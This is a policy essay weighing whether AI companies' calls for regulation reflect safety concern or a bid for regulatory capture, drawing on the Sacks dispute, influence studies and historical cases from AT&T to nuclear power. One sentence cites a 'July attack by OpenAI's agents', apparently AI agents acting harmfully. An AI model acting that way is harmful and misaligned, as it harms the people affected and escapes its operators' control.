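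The 2 percent limit holds only if revenue alone determines which companies the law covers. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would also cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, if their models are large enough. If such a developer had $50 million in revenue, the law would cost it 20 percent of that revenue, but it could afford this because the cost would be less than 1 percent of its research budget.

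Even if the law exempts small companies, their customers may still demand what it requires. A bank or hospital, at the urging of its lawyers or insurers, may ask every AI supplier for the risk reports and outside reviews that the law requires only from large ones. An exempt company would then have to pay the $10 million or lose the sale.

Legislators can also lower the threshold later. Once an agency has inspectors and a rulebook, it can cover smaller companies by changing one number, and an accident involving a small developer's model would create pressure to do so.

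An exemption also doesn't help a startup that loses the model it depends on. Many small companies build products on open-weight models that a larger developer trained. If a law stopped that developer from publishing its models, an exempt startup might have to rent one from a company like Anthropic.

### David Sacks's accusation

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and pointed to the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53, California's disclosure law.

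Sacks repeated the charge on 30 November 2026, in response to Amodei's latest essay, and criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), so the threshold would cover models trained with a hundredth of that computing. Sacks also wrote that the fixed costs might suit a laboratory with "a single model family" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, according to VandeHei and Allen.

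Sacks is right that a compute threshold this low would, on its own, cover companies well behind the frontier. Under Anthropic's June framework, however, a developer must also meet a revenue or research spending test, which would exempt almost every startup. This answers Sacks less well for custom models, because Anthropic did not say clearly whether the computing used to train the original model counts. Amodei also called his November principles "an early outline", so legislators could keep the compute test and drop the financial one, which would justify Sacks's objection.

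Exempting small companies reduces safety, and VandeHei and Allen note that advocates have long warned about the risks of small models. A company might want the law to cover small developers because it wanted to crush startups or because it cared only about safety. Anthropic's willingness to exempt them is evidence that it does not want to crush startups.

The accusation is stronger when it concerns open models. In July 2026 Sacks objected to efforts to label Chinese open models as products of stolen intellectual property. He said the label would discourage American developers from using them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He named two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

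A revenue threshold would not help these companies if they could no longer use the model their products are built on. Anthropic has legitimate reasons to worry about distillation and about dangerous models that nobody can withdraw after release. But it also sells a product that competes with these models, so its position on them is weak evidence of its motives.

An accusation of regulatory capture can serve a commercial purpose as easily as a warning about catastrophe can. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists invest in the kind of companies he says the rules would hurt. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

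### How companies influence the rules

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed experts about how AI companies influence American policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but invited nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

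| Channel | Example from the interviews | Interviews that called it important |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Telling officials that regulation would help China win the AI race | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings and dinners with officials | 13 |
| Influence over academics | Paying for university research | 10 |
| Managing information | Withholding details of the data used in training | 9 |
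| Status | Officials wanting to be close to famous chief executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | Paying for sponsored articles | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Supporting candidates who oppose regulation | 4 |
| Obstructing procedures | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Overloading officials | Flooding an agency with comments | 1 |

Five more channels, including the movement of staff between government and industry, each came up as important in three to six interviews. The sample was small and not random, and the counts do not measure how much any channel changed a policy.

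Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation against competitors, which is what Sacks alleges. One of them said that such barriers were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. Our example supports this, since $10 million is 1 percent of that. Another said that AI companies were not yet seeking protection because they had not turned their technology into a successful business. That reason is weaker now because, according to Karpf, Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would then avoid new spending while their competitors had to catch up, much as Salop and Scheffman described.

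Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to count such behaviour in news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and exaggerating what AI can do. They drew 25 articles at random from a collection they had built, and another 75 from Reuters coverage of AI policy between October 2023 and March 2025. Two researchers read each article and marked every mechanism they found. They recorded 249 instances in total and found none in 11 articles.

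The total depends heavily on judgement and on the choice of articles. Before discussing their disagreements, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the team's own collection but in 3 percent of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. The most common justification they found was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. Companies use these arguments to weaken rules, so the study offers little support for the idea that companies mainly seek strict rules to keep out competitors.

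Neither study can show whether a particular rule is good, because neither set out to compare the harm a rule prevents with the burdens it imposes. A company can use a private dinner to argue for a sensible safety test or for a loophole, and both would count as advocacy. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so proving it requires evidence of harm as well as influence. The harm is difficult to establish. Their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and most of them did not think that companies had already captured American policy.

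### Who sets the terms

Agenda-setting came up more often than any other channel, and the political scientist Dave Karpf and the former OpenAI employee Sarah Shoker both accuse the companies of it. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He objects that Amodei wants the government to require the whole industry to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. As an alternative, Karpf cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission, which she once led, could use its existing powers more aggressively.

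Karpf is especially critical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from the company's investors. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it approved before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

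Amodei's November proposal to require evaluators answers part of this objection, but a legal requirement would not settle who pays them. Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei supports only rules that give Anthropic an advantage, because Amodei supports continued liability for careless harm, which would expose Anthropic as much as anyone.

Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects to the subject of the warnings. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she told the Associated Press in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). She said that other dangers that exist today receive less attention, and pointed out that armies already use AI systems to kill people. The article also lists surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres among the subjects that the companies would find less comfortable.

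Shoker's concern is reasonable, because Amodei did steer senators towards medium-term dangers in 2023 and legislators have limited time. But it applies less to Anthropic's conduct over military AI, since the company has refused some military uses of its models. Some of the dangers the companies warn about are also no longer hypothetical, as the July attack by OpenAI's agents showed.

The Associated Press also linked the warnings to the companies' plans to sell shares. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful, and the company may look like a safer investment than a reckless competitor. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Amodei's Senate testimony came more than three years before the company's share sale, and he published his November proposals after the shares had begun trading. The timing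 in September may still have been convenient. But a call for a slower pace can also worry investors, who might earn less if the government accepted it.

### Why a selfish motive does not make a rule bad

A company that makes seat belts would profit from a law requiring them in every car. The law would save lives even if the company's lobbyists cared only about sales, so it would be a mistake to reject it because of their motives.

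A good rule can also harm competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains that the economist Sam Peltzman accepts much of Stigler's theory but states it less absolutely. The United States requires drug companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small ones. The 2010 financial reforms were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many small banks to close. Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how much safety it provides and whether a cheaper rule could provide as much.

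Stigler made a similar comparison about oil. The government defended its import limits as necessary for national defence, but he replied that an import tax would have served that purpose at lower cost, because the Treasury would have kept the money that went to the refiners. The government's choice of a more expensive method was evidence that defence was not the real purpose.

The same comparison can help judge AI proposals. A large flat licence fee would hurt small companies without making anyone safer than a fee that rose with revenue. A shared fund for evaluators, with the largest companies contributing the most, would harm competition less than making each developer hire its own. The comparison is harder for open models because they cannot be withdrawn once published, so strict tests beforehand may be the only chance to catch a danger.

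A company's motives matter more when it is the only source for a fact, as Anthropic was for its 2023 biology study, because legislators can judge a bill's wording for themselves but can't judge evidence they cannot see.

### What the commercial explanation predicts

If commercial advantage explains the requests, each company should favour the rules that suit its business. A company that sells access to closed models would support limits on open ones, and a company that publishes its models would oppose them. Large developers would accept fixed costs and requirements they already meet, but resist fines that rise with revenue, liability for harm, and inspectors they do not choose or pay. They might also support a mild law to prevent a stricter one.

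Under both explanations, a company would want rules to bind its rivals. The explanations differ most over rules that would burden the company more than its rivals. Amodei's proposed wait before using a new model in research is hard to explain commercially, because the company with the best model may lose the most by waiting. Anthropic's suggestion that legislators could stop an agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk is easier to explain commercially, although the company also had reason to fear political misuse of that power.

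If companies ask for regulation for commercial reasons, we should also expect their support to fade once a bill contains penalties or inspections that could hurt them. In 2024, Wei and colleagues reported that many companies that supported AI regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

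## Companies in other industries that asked to be regulated

AT&T, Philip Morris and Facebook asked for regulation before AI companies did, each after years of resisting it, and enough time has passed to see who gained. Researchers have also read internal papers from AT&T and Philip Morris that contain reasons the companies did not give in public.

### AT&T

When Theodore Vail became president of AT&T in 1907, he set out to turn the American telephone business into a regulated monopoly. AT&T owned the Bell System, a group of telephone companies that competed with thousands of independent ones. Vail's slogan was "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". Mueller (1997) argues in *Universal Service* that Vail used "universal service" to mean that every subscriber could call every other over a network under one company's control, with public commissions supervising its prices and service.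 People later took the phrase to mean an affordable telephone in every home.

In his 1910 annual report, quoted in Mises Wire's *The Telephone, Political Entrepreneurship, and Theodore M. Vail*, Vail wrote that if there was to be regulation "there should also be state protection" from competitors that served only the profitable customers. Investors had not expected him to endorse regulation so frankly, according to *For Public Control*, a newspaper report of the time.

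AT&T was in trouble when Vail took over. It had a complete monopoly until its main patents expired in the 1890s, but by 1907 its market share had fallen to 49.2 percent, according to Yamaguchi's (山口) history of the company under Vail, *ヴェイル時代のベル・システム*. American Heritage describes its finances as "in terrible shape". The competing networks did not connect, so anyone who needed to reach every telephone in town had to pay for two subscriptions. In Louisville, Kentucky, in 1910, 86 percent of the banks with telephones did this, but only 9 percent of the homes.

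The independents replied that competition had made telephones cheaper and far more common. In Indianapolis, a business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 subscribers. After a competitor arrived, a business could reach 21,000 by subscribing to both networks for $94. But many customers disliked having two systems. New York's merchants opposed a second company, and the Chicago Federation of Labor said that duplicate systems "would be a calamity to all users".

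Governments could also have forced the two networks to connect, which would have kept the competition and removed the nuisance. Vail opposed this because small competitors would then share the benefits of Bell's larger network. His fear was reasonable, because after Wisconsin ordered a connection for long-distance calls in the city of La Crosse, Bell's local customers gradually left until its exchange closed. In Los Angeles, an engineer for the city estimated in 1914 that the link would cost about a third of the two companies' combined revenue to run, and he recommended a merger. Voters backed connection anyway in 1915, by 63,194 to 14,921. The city still forced a merger by refusing to renew Bell's franchise, and Bell owned the resulting company.

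AT&T's monopoly developed in stages rather than through a single law. Congress first gave a federal agency authority over telephones in 1910, and many states set up commissions. By 1913 AT&T faced antitrust suits, and the postmaster general wanted the government to own the long-distance lines. To escape both, the company promised the Justice Department, in what became known as the Kingsbury Commitment, that it would stop buying competitors, sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union and open its long-distance lines to independents. To connect, an independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay an extra ten cents a call, and Bell's customers still could not call the independent's. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted these terms, so the commitment was less of a defeat for AT&T than it looked. Within a few years federal officials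 were letting Bell and its competitors swap territories, which left each with local monopolies, and in 1921 Congress removed the remaining limits on mergers.

AT&T gained the most. Mueller found that the mergers did not lower prices and that both Bell and the independents wanted them partly to raise prices. In Kentucky, Bell withheld unified service until it could get a merger and higher rates. The public did get a network on which anyone could call anyone. Medium-sized businesses did well because they no longer needed two subscriptions, but households typically paid more. Mueller does not think AT&T simply outwitted the government, since officials could have used antitrust laws to stop the monopoly and chose not to. Officials and many customers had come to want a single system.

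### Philip Morris

In August 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 they won in the Supreme Court. Shortly afterwards Philip Morris began to say publicly that it wanted the government to regulate tobacco.

*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) traced this change through about 3,000 internal documents released after a legal settlement. Philip Morris said it wanted "tough" but "reasonable" rules. It would accept FDA authority over ingredients, for example, but not the power to eliminate nicotine or make cigarettes taste unappealing. It also wanted to keep a federal law that blocked some damages claims against tobacco companies. When a senator's staff drafted a bill to repeal that protection, the company's chief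 lobbyist told them it would "do everything in our power to kill this bill".

Philip Morris gave different audiences different reasons for supporting FDA regulation. It tested possible explanations on twelve focus groups, which found business motives more believable than moral ones. It therefore told the public that it wanted stability and predictability. An executive told the board that regulation would help the company be seen as a normal, legitimate business. In the company's polling, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of it had fallen from 50 to 35 percent when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. Executives also thought some regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one.

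Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, and its rivals said it wanted to keep that share. Its nearest competitor, Reynolds American, had about 28 percent, according to Investor's Business Daily. Oneindia (2007) reported that critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand. Limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from Marlboro, which was already well known. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called the bill the most anti-competitive "passed by Congress in decades", according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*.

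These complaints were also useful to Philip Morris. McDaniel and Malone quote one of its lawyers telling a congressman that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because the bill would then look less friendly to tobacco. So a rival's objection is weaker evidence of a company's motives than it first appears, even though these rivals' objections were sincere. After the bill passed, Reynolds, Lorillard and several others sued to overturn parts of it. Philip Morris is not among the plaintiffs named in the government's reply, *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009).

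Health groups disagreed about the bills that Philip Morris supported. The American Cancer Society and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids opposed the narrow bills the company backed in 2001 but supported a broader one it backed in 2004. According to Landman, Joel Nitzkin of the American Association of Public Health Physicians called the final version "a big gift to Philip Morris".

Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. The table compares it with what Philip Morris had wanted eight years earlier, using McDaniel and Malone's account and the summary of the Act by Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*

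| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 Act did |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | No FDA power to eliminate it | Let the FDA reduce it, but not to zero |
| Warnings | Text only, on a quarter of the pack | Ordered large graphic warnings on the front and back |
| Advertising | Limits on what children see, but not on what mainly adults see | Let the FDA restrict tobacco advertising generally |
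| State laws | Keep federal preemption | Ended it for advertising but imposed it for product standards |

Philip Morris supported the Act even though it lost on warnings and much of the advertising question, which counts against the idea that it would back only a token law. It could accept these losses because cigarettes already on sale by February 2007 did not need the FDA's approval, while many later products did. Glantz and colleagues wrote that even a perfect law would have helped the company, because any law tends to preserve the existing market and Philip Morris was the market leader.

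The public probably gained too. The FDA got powers over tobacco that it had sought since 1996, including limits on marketing to young people, and tobacco companies had to pay for the regulation. Smoking was already declining, so it is hard to say how much the Act contributed to the decline. Glantz and colleagues feared a repeat of 1965, when Congress required health warnings on cigarette packs but barred states from restricting cigarette advertising. The warnings then helped the companies argue in court that smokers had known the risk.

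### Facebook and FTX

In *The internet needs new rules. Let’s start in these four areas*, published on 30 March 2019, Zuckerberg (2019) asked governments to regulate harmful content, election advertising, privacy, and people's ability to move their data between services. He proposed that independent bodies set standards for harmful content and that every major internet company report quarterly on its handling of such content. He wanted more countries to adopt privacy laws like the European Union's, with penalties for violations. Like the AI companies that complain of a patchwork, he preferred a common framework to rules that varied by country and state.

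When Facebook asked to be regulated, it was the leading social network and in serious political trouble. A year earlier, the public had learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. Meyer (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet*, wrote that the request would have sounded absurd before that scandal and Europe's new privacy law. The request also came days after someone livestreamed a mass shooting in New Zealand on Facebook, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg calls for more government regulation of internet* (2019).

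Facebook already did much of what Zuckerberg requested. It published reports on the content it removed, kept a searchable archive of political advertisements and supported a project for transferring data between services. It also had to obey the European privacy law in Europe. His proposals had a downside for the company, since people who can take their data with them can leave more easily, but he did not suggest limits on Facebook's size or its purchases of competitors.

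Critics attacked the article for different reasons. A news report, *Facebook chief wants 'more active' govt role regulating internet* (2019), described it as an apparent attempt to steer a debate that Facebook could no longer avoid. Meyer defended the fragmented internet that Zuckerberg wanted to prevent. Gillespie's *I Believe We Need a More Active Role for Governments and Regulators* (2019), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, accused Zuckerberg of announcing the end of the open internet.

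Facebook repeated the request in a large advertising campaign, noting that Congress had last passed comprehensive internet rules in 1996. Congress has still not passed a comprehensive federal law on privacy or online content, so Facebook got credit for asking while it kept operating under the old federal rules. A company risks little by asking for a law that the legislature is unlikely to pass. The lack of a law does not prove that Facebook wanted none, because Democrats and Republicans have disagreed for years about whether a federal privacy law should override state laws.

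FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, supported a 2022 Senate bill that would have put much of the crypto market under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Many in the industry expected that agency to be gentler than the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers of decentralised exchanges, which run on software without a central company, feared the bill would favour businesses like FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the bill stalled. A jury later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of stealing billions of dollars from customers. He had seemed responsible to many officials partly because he asked for regulation. Even so, proper supervision of exchanges might have uncovered the fraud earlier.

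### What the requests achieved

| | Did it dominate its market? | Was stricter action likely? | Did its request shape the law? | Did the public benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | About half the market, after losing a monopoly | Yes, antitrust suits or public ownership | Yes | Partly: one connected network, but often higher prices |
| Philip Morris | Yes, with about half the market | The company thought so | Yes, through a compromise | Probably |
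| Facebook | Yes | Yes in Europe, less clearly in the United States | No comprehensive federal law followed | Not through federal law |
| FTX | No, though it was one of the largest exchanges | Possibly | The bill did not pass | No |

Four chosen cases cannot show how often companies ask for regulation for selfish reasons, or how often the public gains from such requests. Writers on AI cite these companies because their motives looked suspicious. People are less likely to remember a company that asked for a sensible rule, got it and caused no scandal. The cases can show how a request may work, but not how likely any particular explanation of Anthropic's or OpenAI's requests is.

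These cases suggest looking at the rules a company opposes as well as the ones it requests. Vail offered to accept price regulation while he was fighting compulsory connection. Philip Morris welcomed FDA regulation while resisting graphic warnings and defending its protection from lawsuits. In both cases, the company was choosing between kinds of regulation when it did not expect to avoid regulation altogether.

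### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI companies share several of these features. They know more than the officials who would regulate them, and they give legislators proposed text, as Philip Morris did when its law firm drafted model bills. They have reason to fear unpredictable government action and differing state laws. A reputation for responsibility is also valuable to them, as it was to Philip Morris.

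No AI company has the settled lead that Philip Morris had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely and have all asked for rules, whereas Philip Morris's main rivals fought the tobacco bill. A law that froze the AI market would also be risky for the companies because the technology changes so quickly. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made this point in his newsletter, Hardcore Software, though he thinks AI companies that ask for regulation are attempting regulatory capture. He recalls that AT&T got the terms it wanted when it settled an antitrust case in 1982 but misjudged what would make money, giving up its local telephone companies to keep long-distance calls and treating mobile phones as an afterthought.

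The timing also differed. AT&T, Philip Morris and Facebook all asked for regulation under pressure, after resisting it for years. Altman and Amodei asked within nine months of ChatGPT's release, before Congress had come close to passing a law on frontier AI.

The largest difference is that AI developers warn that their own product could cause a catastrophe. Vail complained of waste and inconvenience. Zuckerberg acknowledged harmful content on Facebook but described it as a problem for the whole internet. Philip Morris is the closest comparison, since tobacco was killing about 440,000 Americans a year, according to McDaniel and Malone. But independent scientists had established that danger decades earlier, and an appeals court found in 2009 that the cigarette companies had knowingly deceived the public about it. AI companies are warning about disasters that have not happened and that many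 outsiders doubt.

Philip Morris also presented smoking as a risk that informed adults choose for themselves. An AI company cannot say this about an engineered pandemic, which would kill people who had never used its models. Describing such a danger would be a strange risk for a company that wanted only a mild law, because it gives legislators a reason to impose far stricter rules than the company requested, including a ban.

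The warnings still don't prove good faith, because a company can benefit from admitting that its product is dangerous, as cigarette makers did in court. Its position on liability therefore helps show its motives. Philip Morris asked for regulation while fighting to keep its protection from damages claims. Amodei takes nearly the opposite position and wants AI companies to remain liable for careless harm, although Anthropic has lost nothing by it so far.

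## How self-regulation has worked for other dangerous technologies

While AT&T and Philip Morris sought laws that suited them, other industries have tried to calm a frightened public by policing themselves, sometimes hoping to make new laws unnecessary. Biologists did this when they learned to splice genes in the 1970s, and nuclear plant operators, chemical makers and companies that sell synthetic DNA did it later. The results varied widely. The nuclear industry's inspectors helped force out the managers of a badly run plant, while the chemical industry's programme attracted some of the most polluting companies and did not measurably reduce their pollution.

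### The arguments on each side

Self-regulation lets the people who understand a technology write its rules. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, noted that such experts are scarce and that governments cannot match the salaries companies pay them. In 2011 the commission praised the FAA's practice of letting engineers employed by aircraft makers approve some technical data on its behalf. But two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and investigators criticised how much of the aircraft's approval the FAA had delegated to Boeing.

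An industry can also act faster than a legislature. American nuclear companies founded their own inspectorate within nine months of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and they can change its methods without waiting for lawmakers to vote. Self-regulation can cross borders too. Chemical companies run their safety programme in 53 countries, which would have struggled to agree on a single law.

The main argument against self-regulation is that a company can sign a code and ignore it. Lenox (2004) describes three related problems in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. The worst companies may be the most eager to join, because membership makes them look like everyone else (adverse selection). Members may not follow the code once they have joined (moral hazard). Companies that stay out benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing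 to it (free riding).

Companies may also agree on rules that are too weak to matter. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil drilling, which the government often adopted as regulations, but the institute also lobbied against rules that would cost its members money. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission blamed differences in regulation and safety culture.

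Governments may also regulate less because an industry has promised to regulate itself. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating toxic coal ash while electricity companies followed a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee broke and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

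### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Companies sometimes regulate themselves to stop governments from doing it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this as a game in which people who want a law must spend time and money organising a campaign for it. Companies move first, and can voluntarily take enough precautions that the campaign is no longer worth organising.

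Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public, and a campaign to pass it costs 4 and always succeeds. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and gains 6. If companies voluntarily take precautions worth 6, the law would add only 4, the same as the cost of the campaign, so nobody has a reason to start one. The public is as well off as if it had campaigned for the law. The companies are better off because they avoid the last and often most expensive precautions.

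| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary precautions that prevent it | Public's net gain from campaigning for the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | None | None, so nobody campaigns |

Companies therefore take the most voluntary action when the public can organise easily, and none when it cannot organise at all. Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence for this in data on toxic chemicals, where a growing threat of regulation, which they measured by membership of conservation groups, led companies to release less. They also identified conditions under which voluntary action leaves everyone better off, counting the costs of political campaigning.

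The public can lose if it overestimates the precautions companies will take. If companies promise precautions worth 6 but deliver 2, the promise may still prevent the campaign. The public also loses if companies keep their promise only until legislators lose interest, or if they make campaigning more expensive by lobbying against it. The people who decide not to campaign may not be the ones who would suffer in a disaster.

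*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which political scientists asked voters, activists and government officials to respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. This is a problem for anyone who supports self-regulation as a first step, because the full participation a programme needs to work well also makes a stricter law least likely.

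### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Some feared that a common gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory carrying genes from a tumour virus. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied with the request.

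About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed on precautions that increased with the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weakened to survive outside them. They advised against a few experiments altogether.

These rules were voluntary until June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's biological research, issued guidelines that bound every institution receiving its money for recombinant DNA research. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave patients abroad cells altered with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and lost federal grants as a result. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many said they would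 follow them. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed.

No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA experiments, and the NIH relaxed its rules as the evidence improved. But the precautions may have mattered less than the fact that the experiments were safer than Berg had feared. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had decided to impose and then lift the moratorium. The Asilomar agenda also omitted biological weapons, although they were an obvious danger of the new technology.

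The scientists were in an unusually good position to restrain themselves. Few laboratories were involved, the pause was short, and most of the researchers depended on public money. Little business was at stake either, since Genentech, the first large company to use the method, was not founded until 1976.

### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies in Canada launched the Responsible Care programme the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. The industry's poor reputation was a problem for all of its companies, since polls showed that most people did not distinguish between them. Between 1980 and 1990 the proportion of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. According to Nash, who studied codes like Responsible Care,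 trade associations impose them only in industries that people distrust or think inherently unsafe.

The American programme had six codes containing more than 100 practices, but it did not say how much pollution a company had to cut. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet its duty to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had never expelled a member for failing to comply, partly because competition law often limits how far companies may punish their competitors.

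King and Lenox compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using a sample of 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants. The emissions data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public record to which American factories must report.

The two researchers weighted 246 chemicals by the smallest spill the government requires companies to report, because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others and a simple total of pounds emitted would have been misleading. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant would normally emit given its size and the kind of product it made. Plants that emitted more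 than this scored badly, and the researchers measured how each company's average score changed from year to year.

Companies with high emissions for their size and products were more likely to be members, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but this result is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, a check that relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that membership slowed it.

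The programme may still have done some good. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, which King and Lenox suggest may be because the programme drew attention to them. Their study measured routine pollution rather than accidents, although the programme began after an accident. Serious accidents are too rare to show which companies are careful, and anyone judging AI companies by their lack of disasters will have the same difficulty.

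By 2002 the association had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It then required independent auditors to certify each member's management system. King and Lenox's data end years earlier, so they cannot show whether certification reduced pollution. But King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited their study with a direct role in improving the association's programme. The study was possible only because a law required the factories to publish their emissions.

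### Nuclear power

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards in addition to obeying stricter government ones, and in December nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) used more than a hundred interviews to explain why INPO had, in his view, been surprisingly successful. The companies were hostages of each other because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

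The oil spill commission studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil drilling. Every two years, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection alone. An inspection took five to six weeks, two of them at the site. INPO paid its staff about what the industry would, which kept their expertise equal to that of the people they inspected.

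Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the 26 companies' chief executives and read out every grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

A bad grade also cost money. The companies insured their plants through a mutual insurer they owned, which charged less for sites with good grades. It would probably have stopped insuring any company that left INPO, and none had left. The companies also share the cost of injuries to the public. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must contribute if the damage from an accident at any reactor exceeds the first layer of insurance. Devanney, who argues that INPO is far more effective than the government's regulator, calls this arrangement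 a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry acted so quickly.

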